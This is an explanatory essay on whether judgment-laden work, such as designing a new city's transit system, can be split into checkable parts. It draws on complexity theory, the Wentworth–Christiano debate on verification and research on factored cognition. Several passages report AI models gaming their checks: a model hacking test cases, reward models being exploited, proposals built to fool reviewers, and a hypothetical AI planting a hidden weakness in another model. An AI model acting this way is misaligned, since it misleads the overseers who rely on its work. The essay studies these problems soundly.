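# Can judgment-laden tasks be split into checkable parts and a small human remainder?

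## What exactly is the hope, and what would have to be true?

A task is judgment-laden if nobody can fully state or test its success without asking people what they think of the result. Examples include explaining a subject well, designing a product that people will use, and doing good research. Such work is hard to delegate because whoever hands it over must either trust the result or examine it closely, which takes skill and time. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this harder because AI systems produce plans, papers and programs faster than people can read them.

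One proposed solution is to split the task into parts. A fixed procedure may be able to check much of what makes a design or a piece of research good, such as whether a calculation is right or a program runs. People could then hand those parts to contractors or machines and keep only a few decisions about goals and a few choices among finished results. The idea is hard to assess when stated this loosely, so it helps to consider a specific task.

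### A transit system for a new city

Suppose a government is building a city on empty land, asks a very capable AI system to design a mass transit system for it, and then has to decide whether to build that system. The example comes from Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models*. Human planners already split this job into stages, with the output of each stage serving as the input to the next. According to Schmidt and Schöbel's *Planning and optimizing transit lines* (2024), planners usually fix the stops and the direct connections between them first, then the lines and how often each one runs, then the timetable, the vehicles and the crews.

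A fixed procedure can check the answers to many of the questions along the way. An engineer can recompute whether a viaduct will carry the weight of a full train. A program can check that every train in a timetable has time to reach its next stop and that no two trains need the same stretch of track at once.

Capacity is similar, and the check is simple in the basic model that Schmidt and Schöbel describe. If 2,300 passengers an hour need to cross the link between two neighbouring stops and each vehicle holds 200, at least 12 vehicles must cross it each hour (2,300 divided by 200, rounded up). Track and signals also set a maximum, say 20. To check a proposed set of lines, one adds up the hourly frequencies of all the lines that use the link, sees whether the sum falls between 12 and 20, and does the same for every other link. The estimated cost is the cost of running each line once, times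 its frequency, added over all lines. Finding whole-number frequencies that satisfy every link at once is much harder. The problem is strongly NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method stays fast on every large case.

Questions like these are verifiable, meaning that a fixed procedure can settle them without relying on anyone's opinion. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, warns that a verifiable score is easy to produce and repeatable but can still differ from the goal behind it. For example, a timetable can satisfy every constraint and still be useless to a nurse whose shift ends after the last train.

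Other parts of the plan seem to need judgment from the start, such as deciding whom the lines should serve. The transit consultant Jarrett Walker, in *Purpose-Driven Public Transport*, sorts most answers into patronage goals and coverage goals. Patronage goals call for frequent service where many people live, and planners measure them in passengers per hour or kilometre of service. Coverage goals call for some service nearly everywhere, including for people who cannot drive, and planners usually measure them by the percentage of residents and jobs within a set distance of a stop. Both measures are verifiable, but the goals conflict. Below about 12 dwellings per hectare, a strict patronage policy would run only school trips, while a coverage policy would still provide a bus. Walker writes that the question of how to divide resources between the two "obviously has no technical answer".

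There is also no obvious procedure for deciding how many homes a new station may displace, or how many years of noise a street's residents should put up with. And somebody has to judge whether the finished plan works as a whole, because every line and station might be fine on its own and the city could still be awkward to cross.

Decomposition is splitting a task into subtasks that different people or machines can do and check separately, as planners do when they separate lines from timetables. Framing comes before decomposition and means deciding what the problem is, which parts it has and what counts as success in each, for instance whether the aim is to move commuters or to reach everyone. Integration is combining the finished parts into a whole that serves its purpose. The human residue is whatever still needs human judgment after every verifiable part has been delegated to other people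 or machines. The interface is the set of points where that judgment enters the process, such as a council vote on goals or a final choice between two complete designs.

### The argument and its premises

The hope is that most of the value of a judgment-laden task can come from verifiable subtasks, so that people are needed only at a narrow interface. As an argument, it rests on four premises:

1. Asymmetry: checking a part costs much less than producing it.
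2. Composition: parts that each pass their check add up to a good whole.
3. Framing: somebody can supply the split and the criteria cheaply and correctly.
4. Residue: the human work left over is small, and people do it reliably.

All four have to hold, at least for the parts that carry most of the value.

Suppose asymmetry fails. A planner can write in a minute that a tram along the river will draw 20,000 residents to its banks, but the city may need ten years to find out whether that is true. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the similar example of a new diet, which is easy to propose but takes years to test. If much of the transit plan rests on claims like these, the government must either pay for the checking, which may cost as much as the planning did, or accept the claims on trust, which leaves the original problem unsolved.

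Composition can fail even when each part is optimal on its own. Schiewe and Schöbel (2021), in *Integrated Optimization of Sequential Processes*, give a small example with two planning stages. The first stage chooses an amount *x* between 0 and 1 and pays *x*. The second stage then pays as little as it can, an amount *y* that must be at least 1 − *Nx*, where *N* is some large number. Here *x* can stand for money spent on better track at the terminus, and *y* for money spent on the extra vehicles that bad track makes necessary. Take *N* = 100. The first team considers only its own costs and chooses *x* = 0. The second team must then pay 1, so the total is 1. A planner considering both stages would have spent 0.01 on track and nothing on vehicles. The stage-by-stage plan costs a hundred times as much, although each team can prove that its own decision was optimal given what came before.

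Schiewe and Schöbel call the extra cost, relative to the best joint plan, the price of sequentiality. In the example it equals *N* − 1, so it has no upper limit. For their own model of transit planning, they prove a limit under mild assumptions, but it is loose. With an hourly timetable counted in minutes, it allows an extra cost of 59 times the optimum. Planning everything jointly would remove the problem, but it is hard even on a toy network of eight stops. The joint problem there has about 70,000 variables, and for some of the weightings of cost against travel time that they tried, the solver could not find a provably optimal plan within an hour. Joining only some of the stages is easier, but it can make the overall plan worse than if each stage were planned in turn, unless the joined stages are the last ones.

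Mistakes in framing are harder to notice. The models that Schmidt and Schöbel survey take the number of passengers between each pair of stops as an input. Most also start from a given list of candidate lines, and the choice of list significantly affects the quality of the result. In a new city nobody is travelling yet, so the passenger numbers are a forecast. If the forecaster counts journeys to work but forgets journeys to schools and hospitals, the plan will still pass its capacity check on every link, because the check compares the plan with the forecast. More checks of that kind would not reveal the mistake.

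The premise also requires that framing take little effort. A government would gain little if specifying its transit system took as long as it would take a planner to design one. In a related field, training AI agents to operate computer screens, *UI-Mate* (2026) describes writing checkable tasks by hand as expensive, because the instruction, the starting set-up and the scoring rule all have to agree. Its developers automated the work, and had to test separately whether each scoring rule captured what the instruction meant.

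Walker's practice is an encouraging illustration of the residue premise. He explains the trade-off between patronage and coverage to the public, then elected officials set the percentage for each, and professionals design a network to match. The interface between officials and professionals is very narrow, since one number is enough to specify the split. Human Transit's *Basics*, a plain-language account of the trade-off, uses a 60/40 split as its example. Streetsblog SF's *Jarrett Walker Empty Buses Serve a Purpose* (2013) reports that Reno, Nevada, chose 80 percent for patronage and 20 for coverage, the most lopsided split Walker had seen.

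Yet the technical step also requires judgment. To work out how an existing network divides between the two goals, Walker's analysts ask whether each stretch of a route would still exist if maximum patronage were the only aim. He grants that this question "requires considerable judgment". Analysts who test for coverage first also get different totals from those who test for patronage first, and Walker regards both methods as valid. In Schiewe and Schöbel's joint model, somebody must likewise decide how much an hour of passengers' time is worth in money, and different weights can give different plans. If choices like these keep multiplying, the residue is no longer small. The premise also fails if the residue is small but people don't do it reliably, as when officials vote for 80/20 without being able to picture the bus map that follows from it.

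Changing a split to satisfy one premise can also make the others harder to satisfy. Finer pieces tend to be easier to check, which helps asymmetry, but they also require somebody to write more criteria and create more places where good parts can combine into a bad whole. Evidence that one premise holds for a given split is therefore weak evidence for the argument unless the other three hold for the same split.

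### Who wants the conclusion

People who delegate work have the most ordinary reason to want it split into checkable parts. A city council cannot redo the plan it commissions, so it would like to accept or reject the plan using checks it can carry out. It may also want protection from blame. Walker reports that many elected officials like the percentage policy because it spares them accusations of favouring one area over another. When a resident complains of sparse service, the agency can show that the service follows from a policy the officials chose openly.

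Developers of AI want the conclusion because of how they train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a second model that has learned from people's choices between answers and predicts which answers they would prefer. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly available language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for a variant that puts a checking function in place of the second model. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the reward is

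*v*(*x*, *y*) = *α* if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise,

where *α* is a fixed number (the developers used 10). Training maximizes the average reward, minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from its starting point. The developers used about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, which a program marked by comparing the final answer with a key, and half were instructions with constraints that a program could test. The gains were modest. The smaller model's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 84.3 to 87.6 percent, and the larger model, already above 93 percent, did not improve on that test.

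Much larger gains followed within months. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, purely on rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, although this training included no human examples of reasoning to imitate. The developers did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had found that a model under heavy training learns to exploit them. They concluded that the method could in time solve any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however complex it is for people, but noted that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing.

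*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (September 2025) calls verifiable rewards the de facto training method wherever a program can check answers against the truth. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy says that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. A frequency-setting puzzle on a simulated network meets these conditions, but a real city cannot start afresh once it has dug its tunnels. Developers can therefore use verifiable rewards to train models on any part of a judgment-laden task that someone manages to make verifiable, while the rest has to improve by weaker means. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that verifiable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality and that subjective tasks still need human feedback. Developers have also begun to score open-ended answers against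 rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria, though *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that these scores depend strongly on the quality of the model that applies the rubric.

Some safety researchers have a third motive. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that an AI system with a good model of what people approve of may produce transit plans that look good to its examiners but aren't. They want more work on useful systems that know little about people, which they say would mean turning useful tasks into "well-specified, human-independent tasks". This is close to the hope, but it also requires the machine's share of the work to contain as little information about people as possible.

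### A strong version and a weak one

The claim that judgment-laden tasks break down into checkable parts can be strong or weak. In the strong version, nearly all of a task's value lies in the verifiable parts. The council would set a few numbers and get back a plan that passed its checks and was about as good as the best planners could have made. In the weak version, the verifiable parts need only hold enough of the value to make handing them to machines very useful. Planners might still spend months with residents, redraw the lines twice and overrule the software on where to put a station, while machines produced and checked the timetables, vehicle schedules and cost estimates.

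The human part of a task can take a small share of the working hours and still account for a large share of the value. A council can vote for an 80/20 split in one evening, and engineers may then spend years on the viaducts. But the vote determines which neighbourhoods get a bus at all, and if much of the plan's value depends on that, the strong version is false of transit planning. A defender of the strong version would have to argue that any sensible split does nearly as well as any other, so that most of the value lies in carrying it out properly.

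The weak version requires each premise to hold only in part. It can hold even if the residue is large and experts need weeks to get the framing right. The parts can also fit together badly, provided that somebody notices before construction starts. This is enough for a developer looking for training tasks, since each additional verifiable part is useful even if the remainder never becomes verifiable. A council that wants to sign off on a plan without employing its own planners needs something much closer to the strong version. So do Kumar and Garrabrant, because any judgment that people cannot supply at the interface would have to come from a machine that models those people.

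## Is checking work easier than doing it?

The premise that checking work is easier than doing it clearly holds for setting train frequencies, which are hard to find but quick to check. Computer scientists have an exact theory of this kind of gap between finding and checking, and people who expect to delegate judgment-laden work to AI often appeal to it.

### Answers that come with a witness

A person factoring 8,633 by hand can try dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, and will succeed on the twenty-fourth attempt, with 89. Anyone given the pair 89 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. The pair is a witness, meaning extra information that makes an answer quick to check. The gap between finding and checking widens as the numbers grow. If each factor has 100 digits, multiplying them on paper takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications, while trying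 each prime in turn would take more than 10<sup>96</sup> divisions. Better methods exist, but nobody has published one that stays fast on ordinary computers as the numbers grow.

In complexity theory, P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every true "yes" has a witness, which is evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, NP includes the question of whether a number has a factor in a given range. For 8,633 and the range 2 to 90, the witness is 89. NP also includes the question of whether a Sudoku grid of any size has a solution, because a program can quickly check a completed grid. Every question in P is also in NP, because a program can ignore the witness and quickly work out the answer itself. Most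 computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are not in P, so that P ≠ NP.

If they are right, some questions have witnesses that are quick to check but no method that answers them quickly in every case. This is a weaker claim than "checking is easier than doing". It concerns how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with their size, and leaves open how hard a particular puzzle or a particular city's network is. It also would not show that factoring is hard, because factoring might be one of the easy questions in NP.

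It also doesn't show how many everyday tasks have witnesses, because NP contains only questions that have them. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), makes this point in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks the intuition that checking is easier comes from looking at problems that are easy to check, where it is unsurprisingly true.

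The definition also requires a witness only for a "yes" answer. A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows of a short witness that would prove, for every large Sudoku without a solution, that none exists.

### The everyday evidence

Theory does not settle whether checking work is easier than doing it, so much depends on ordinary cases. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, collects several in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Spectators who could never play professional football can see which team is playing better. Buyers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. Employers spend a small fraction of their staff's working hours assessing them, and if the assessments were worthless, firms that skipped them should be outcompeting the rest.

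Leike proposes that AI systems do most alignment research while people concentrate on evaluating it, so he wants the principle to cover research as well. His evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that once had two committees review the same papers. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each), yet the committees agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject. Leike puts the figure at 94 percent for accepting the most highly rated papers.

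Chance alone would produce much of the 77 percent agreement. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree on 62.5 percent of papers (0.25² + 0.75²). The reviewers covered about two-fifths of the distance from chance to full agreement, which is a real but modest signal. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, which is quite different from discovering something true. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which compares his views with those of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Wentworth gives the example of a paper on how a protein affects inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for manipulated statistics, but the paper alone does not contain enough information to show whether its result is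 right.

Leike also argues that if alignment research were as hard to judge as to do, someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it again. This shows how bad things would be if the principle failed for research, but not that it holds. The answer probably varies by field. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* sorts kinds of research by how people evaluate them.

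Wei turned the asymmetry into a forecast in 2025. His "verifier's law" is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and he expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
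5. The check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1 meets all five conditions. A program can test thousands of arrangements for overlaps and rank them by the size of the outer hexagon. Explaining a subject well fails the first condition. The forecast that a riverside tram will attract 20,000 residents fails the second, because it can't be checked for about ten years. These are conditions for training, which needs huge numbers of attempts, so they are stricter than the needs of a single customer, such as a city that can take a week to check one viaduct.

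Wei names some tasks that are as hard to check as to do, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Following another person's data-processing program can take as long as writing a new one. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and he cites Brandolini's law, the saying that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. His example of an untested diet belongs in the same group. Even one of his examples of easy checking is doubtful. He writes that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly, but a layperson who sees the photographs load can't tell whether strangers can read private messages.

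Preparation can make work easier to check relative to doing it. With an answer key, anyone can mark a mathematics competition, and with enough test cases, a program can check short pieces of code. Somebody still has to write the key or the tests, so part of the effort moves from checking to preparation.

### The program that halts

Wentworth's counterexample is a task for which producing is trivial and checking is impossible. A program halts if it eventually finishes. Writing one that halts takes a minute, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. The matching check is to take any program whatever and decide whether it halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, and the reasoning is short:

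1. Suppose that a perfect checker, *H*, exists. Given any program and an input for it, *H* always finishes and correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs for ever".
2. Use *H* to build another program, *D*. Given the text of a program, *D* runs *H* to find out what that program does with its own text as input. If *H* outputs "halts", *D* loops for ever. If *H* outputs "runs for ever", *D* stops.
3. Now run *D* on its own text. If *H* outputs "halts", *D* loops for ever, and if *H* outputs "runs for ever", *D* stops. *H* is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

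Christiano, who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, was among the readers who thought this proved little about delegation. The writer can choose one easy program, while the checker must handle every possible program. He compared it to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can do it by making a twelve-inch pile, but checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall". A customer who receives that pile can ask for a taller one instead of measuring it. Similarly, a customer who orders a program that halts can send back one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and halts only if it finds one.

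Another commenter replied that the producer should have to supply a witness, such as a proof that a program halts. If the proof is too hard to follow, the customer can reject the program along with it. Simple programs need hardly any proof. For example, a program with no loops and no code that calls itself plainly halts.

The commenters also discussed a counterexample from arithmetic, in which multiplying two large primes is easy but recognising that a number is the product of exactly two primes can be very hard. A witness solves this problem too, because whoever made 8,633 by multiplying 89 and 97 can hand over the factors.

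Engineers often design systems so that they don't need to do the hard check. Another comment on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the example of websites that publish their users' writing. Users can write harmless web code, but it is difficult to verify that a given piece of code is harmless, so many sites accept only a simpler format that gives users few ways to do damage.

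These replies work well against the halting example. But a customer who sends work back also loses good work whose quality is hard to demonstrate. That hardly matters with halting programs, since there are endless programs that obviously halt. It matters more for a government that wants a transit system in an empty city. Every plan depends on a passenger forecast that no planner can prove, so a government that rejected all such plans would have nothing to build.

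### Work built to mislead

Wentworth answered that borderline cases were irrelevant, because the check has to work on whatever input arrives, and an adversary will look for inputs that fool both the checking procedure and the person using it. Sending back unclear work does not catch work designed to mislead, because that work looks clear. Leike accepts that such work may be much harder to evaluate. He imagines a malicious AI system that writes training code for another model and plants a secret weakness in that model by controlling only the random numbers. A reviewer who does not know that this is possible will approve the code.

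Training can reward deception that nobody intended. According to an objection in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a system that learns to produce research proposals that look promising to a reviewer will also be rewarded for proposals that fool the reviewer. Leike describes a related problem in coding in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier Anthropic model that had gone through a lot of reinforcement learning, tended to "hack" test cases by writing code that passed the tests without doing the job.

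Wentworth and Christiano then argued about how much a checker must catch. Wentworth said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If they faced the death penalty for overlooking an error, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that if authors faced the same penalty for making an error, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He also said that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

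Whether a meaningful chance of catching a fault is enough depends on how much damage one missed fault can do. Suppose a checker catches 30 percent of deliberate faults. A contractor who plants ten, each with the same independent chance of discovery, has less than a 3 percent chance of getting them all through (0.7<sup>10</sup>). If the contractor would lose the business after being caught, those odds are a strong deterrent. But if a single fault can bring down a bridge, the contractor needs to plant only one, which has a 70 percent chance of getting through.

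### "Here is a flaw" and "there is no flaw"

Christiano's main answer was to apply the asymmetry again, this time to finding flaws. Finding a security flaw in a large program can be extremely hard, because an attacker can concentrate on one spot while the defender has to cover everything. But a claimed flaw is usually easy to check. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) gives the same example. If a second AI system names the line of code and an input that makes it go wrong, a programmer can run that input and see whether it does. The hope is that AI systems will search for each other's mistakes and people will judge the results. Christiano's proposals for delegating parts of a question to helpers, who delegate in turn, need this to work at every level.

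A single input that breaks a program proves that the program has a flaw, but the claim that it has no flaw covers every possible input. If a program accepts any string of 16 lower-case letters, there are about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> possible inputs, and a machine testing a billion a second would need more than a million years to try them all. NP problems have the same asymmetry. The harmful input is a witness that can be checked, like the completed Sudoku, but there is no comparable witness to show that no harmful input exists.

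A mathematical proof can sometimes cover every input to a program at once, but it has to start from an exact statement of what the program should do. Wentworth doubts that using proofs saves much labour. If he outsourced part of an app, he expects that stating what he wanted in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code. He also expects that a good security specialist would distrust the proof's assumptions.

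A commenter pressed Christiano on the difference between the two claims. An AI system reports a problem, people fix it, and the system reports another, but nobody gains a reason at any stage to believe that the program does exactly what they want. Fixes can also conflict. For example, it is trivial to design a medical test that never misses a disease, or one that never raises a false alarm, but much harder to design one that avoids both errors.

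The objection is right that a list of confirmed flaws cannot guarantee that no others remain. But a search that finds nothing is still evidence that the work is sound, and the better the searcher, the stronger the evidence. Suppose one program in ten has a serious flaw, and a searcher finds 80 percent of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent. A searcher that finds only 20 percent would lower it only to about 8 percent.

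Using a failed search in this way requires knowing the searcher's success rate. Leike describes a way to measure it. Researchers add a subtle flaw to a real answer, show evaluators either the original or the flawed version, and see who finds the flaw. His team used planted flaws to test whether critiques written by a language model help people evaluate summaries, and people with the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. He warned that flaws planted by people may be easy to find, so this method may overstate how often evaluators would find flaws chosen by a capable adversary.

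The two men also disagreed about whether people can always recognise a flaw once it is pointed out. Christiano asked for an example of a software vulnerability that is really hard to confirm even then. He had looked at some results of the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks after an explanation. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice hard-to-confirm vulnerabilities even if they were common, so the lack of known examples proves little. He added that juries are notoriously unreliable even when lawyers point out the holes in each other's cases. Christiano replied that researchers can look for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and that in software anyone who claims a vulnerability can prove it by breaking in.

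Christiano's argument is stronger in software, because people can run an attack instead of arguing about whether it would work. That advantage disappears when running the program is dangerous. Leike considers it an open question whether reviewing code is still easier than writing it when the reviewer isn't allowed to run it. He suggests that if the code might break out of its test environment, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

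### Refrigerators and air conditioners

Wentworth sees consumer goods as evidence against the premise that checking work is easier than doing it, even though buyers have every reason to judge well and can use what they buy. He thinks that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find a flaw he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws, because unnoticed flaws do not affect sales.

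His example of a refrigerator goes further. He wants the one that is best by his own long-term values, but he cannot write down a test for that, however complicated. Even if an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was best for him, he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct. One commenter objected that this is not a "problem" in the sense of complexity theory, because it has no exact statement. Counting the solutions of a logical formula, by contrast, is an exact task, though most theorists believe its answers are hard to check. The objection is fair as a matter of theory, but it further weakens the asymmetry premise, because faster checking cannot help a buyer who does not know what to check.

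Leike's smartphone example and Wentworth's refrigerator example are compatible. A shopper can tell which of two phones is nicer to hold far more easily than they could build one, but may miss a fault that both phones share. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether either phone is good. Leike himself gives nutritional supplements as a case where evaluation is hard. Buyers would need laboratory equipment to evaluate them, and low-quality products flood the market.

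Wentworth tested the general disagreement on one product, a top-rated portable air conditioner with a single hose. He had complained about it in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), calling the design "stupidly inefficient". A single-hose air conditioner takes air from the room, heats some of it and blows it out of the window, so warm outdoor air leaks in to replace it. A second hose would bring in outdoor air to carry the heat away, and the indoor air would stay in the room. Wentworth found no customer review that mentioned the leak, even among the one-star reviews.

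Christiano thought the effect was real but much smaller than this language implied. For each unit of air that leaves through the hose, an equal unit comes in from outside, so the fraction of the cooling lost is roughly

(outside temperature − inside temperature) ÷ (exhaust temperature − inside temperature).

With 32°C outside, 27°C inside and 54°C in the exhaust, that is 5/27, or about 19 percent. He put the true figure at 25 to 30 percent, citing official efficiency ratings and a test by the review site Wirecutter. Wentworth distrusted both sources. He found that the official rating gave 80 percent of its weight to conditions where the outside air was only 1.6°C warmer than the air inside, and that Wirecutter had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine.

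In *Preregistration*, johnswentworth (2022) described a test and predicted its result before collecting the data. He planned to attach a second hose, made of cardboard, to his own air conditioner, run it in a closed bedroom with and without that hose, wait for the temperature to settle, and measure how much cooler the room was than the air outside. He was about 90 percent confident that the difference would be at least 50 percent larger with two hoses, and his median guess was a doubling. Christiano's estimate implied an increase of 33 to 43 percent.

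Both forecasts were wrong on the measure that Wentworth had announced. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports that at low fan speed the room was 11.4°C cooler than outside with one hose and 12.6°C cooler with two, a 10 percent increase. At high speed the differences were 10.4°C and 12.3°C, a 19 percent increase. But the room was still 7.3°C cooler than outside with the machine switched off, probably because neighbouring rooms were cooler or because it warmed up slowly, so much of the difference Wentworth had measured did not come from the air conditioner.

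He therefore compared the room's temperature in each high-speed test with its temperature when the machine was off. One hose had cooled the room by 1.4°C and two hoses by 2.8°C, which matched his guess of a factor of two. He warned readers to be suspicious of an analysis chosen after the fact, and the choice does change the result. Subtracting 7.3°C from both high-speed differences instead gives 3.1°C and 5.0°C, a factor of only 1.6.

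Christiano replied that the experiment did not meaningfully change his estimate for typical use. He had made two mistakes that cancelled out, guessing too high an exhaust temperature and overlooking a point about air leaking into buildings that roughly halved the loss. After another reader raised humidity, he moved his estimate up to 35 to 40 percent. He had missed considerations but accepted them once others pointed them out, and he connected this with his view that checking is easier than producing.

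Temperature readings could not show whether buyers had chosen badly. Wentworth thought a second hose, at $20, was obviously worth adding to a $300 to $500 air conditioner. Commenters answered that one hose had made the room comfortable on a hot day, and that someone who uses the machine one week a year may care more about price. One found that only 3 of 694 models at a Dutch retailer had two hoses, and took this as a sign that the market was giving people what they needed. Another replied that two hoses probably provide more cooling for the money and that buyers don't realise it. The episode is weak evidence about products in general, since Wentworth picked the example himself. It is better evidence about measurement, because he designed a verifiable test and published the plan in advance, yet the test mostly measured something other than whether buyers had chosen badly.

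### When the premise holds

A person deciding whether to delegate a part can compare two costs. Let *g* be the cost of doing the part oneself, *F* the one-off cost of preparing a check, *n* the number of answers that will share it, and *c* the cost of each use. Let *L* be the loss from a serious flaw, *q* the chance that delegated work still contains one after passing the check, and *r* the chance that one's own work would. Leaving aside what the producer charges, delegation pays when

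*F*/*n* + *c* + *qL* < *g* + *rL*.

Christiano's reply about the death sentence is why *r* is included, since people who do the work themselves also make mistakes. A witness lowers *c*, as does requiring producers to work in a form that is easy to check, if enough good work can take that form. An adversary raises *q*, and so does a claim that covers every case, unless a proof or a searcher with a known success rate lowers it. If the buyer can undo a mistake, *L* is small and a check that misses some mistakes will do. If nobody can state what counts as success, as with the refrigerator, no amount of spending on *F* will produce a check the buyer can trust.

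The effort of building a check matters less when the check is used on many answers. A developer who trains a model can use one scoring program on millions of attempts, while a government that builds one city may use a check once. For the transit plan, the test for clashes between trains does well in all respects. Any clash is easy to point to, a program can confirm that there are none because the timetable lists every train, and the same program will work for the next city. A promise that passengers can escape from every station in any fire is harder to check, because it covers fires that nobody has imagined and *L* is large. For the forecast of riverside residents, *c* includes building the tram and waiting ten years.

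## Can a hard question be answered by splitting it into small ones?

The composition premise, that good parts add up to a good whole, failed for the two planning teams that each considered only their own costs. It might hold better for reasoning, because a hard question often contains easier ones. Researchers have tested whether people and machines can answer the hard question by answering the easier ones separately.

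### A researcher who can consult copies of herself

Factored cognition is the idea of solving a complex thinking task by repeatedly breaking it into smaller subtasks. Each subtask must be self-contained, so that somebody can solve it without knowing the larger task. Goldhaber and Evans, in *solving math problems by relay*, contrast this with ordinary teamwork, in which everyone knows the team's goal.

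Christiano's idealised version is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person receives a question, limited time and a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she had the same machine. In effect, she delegates to copies of herself, who can delegate to further copies. This can continue without limit in the ideal version, but any real version has to stop at copies who answer directly.

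Suppose a researcher has one hour to find out whether caffeine improves learning in college students, an example adapted from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. She can't read the literature in that time, so she delegates three questions in order:

1. Which randomised trials gave students caffeine for at least six weeks and then compared final exam results?
2. Which of those trials have clear methodological flaws?
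3. What do the remaining trials show when combined?

The copy who gets the second question receives a list of 12 trials and passes each one to a different copy. One of these copies finds that 30 of 100 students dropped out of the caffeine group but only 5 of 100 dropped out of the other group. She asks another copy whether that could distort the exam results, hears that it could, and reports the trial as flawed. The researcher, who hasn't opened a paper herself, learns that nine trials passed review and that together they show a small benefit, so she answers "probably, a little."

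This tree can fail even if every copy does her job. Two of the nine trials might describe the same students. Each trial looks sound to the copy who reads it, but the combined result counts those students twice. The researcher could ask whether any trials overlap, but she would have to think of the question, and comparing 12 trials in pairs takes 66 comparisons.

A real version would replace the copies with trained models. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI alignment research, Beth Barnes describes training a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then hands subtasks to that model, and a second model learns to imitate the two working together. The second model stands in for a two-level tree, and each repetition adds a level. A commenter on *solving math problems by relay* says small tasks are appealing because it is much easier to collect examples of what a person does in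 ten minutes than in ten years.

Another argument holds that every question can be split in principle, because human judgment and whatever an AI system does to reach an answer are both computations. The extended Church-Turing thesis, a conjecture, says that a simple step-by-step machine can reproduce any computation with only a polynomial slowdown. So it seems that there are always small steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* accepts this but points out that there may be far too many of them. If the slowdown squares the number of steps, an answer that takes an AI system a million steps would take a trillion steps that people can follow.

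### Early tests with people

In autumn 2018 Goldhaber worked with Ought, a research organisation that studied factored cognition, on a relay for programmers. The problems came from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles require both mathematical insight and working code. Each player spent ten minutes on a problem and then passed their notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

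The players spent 48 hours in total, or 72 minutes per problem, while one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. This suggests the relay was inefficient, but the comparison is rough because the players were new to the format and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

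The longest chain is more informative than the averages. It had 41 players, and a single wrong line of code was still in the program when it reached the last player. Finding the bug required understanding both the problem and the program, which is hard to do in ten minutes. One participant recalled that he made the most progress when he found a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which he could do without understanding the rest. At other times he found ten pages of notes and spent his whole turn reading them.

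In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) arranged each argument as a tree of claims and evidence. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and the subclaims with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges thought any step too weak, the procedure rejected the whole claim.

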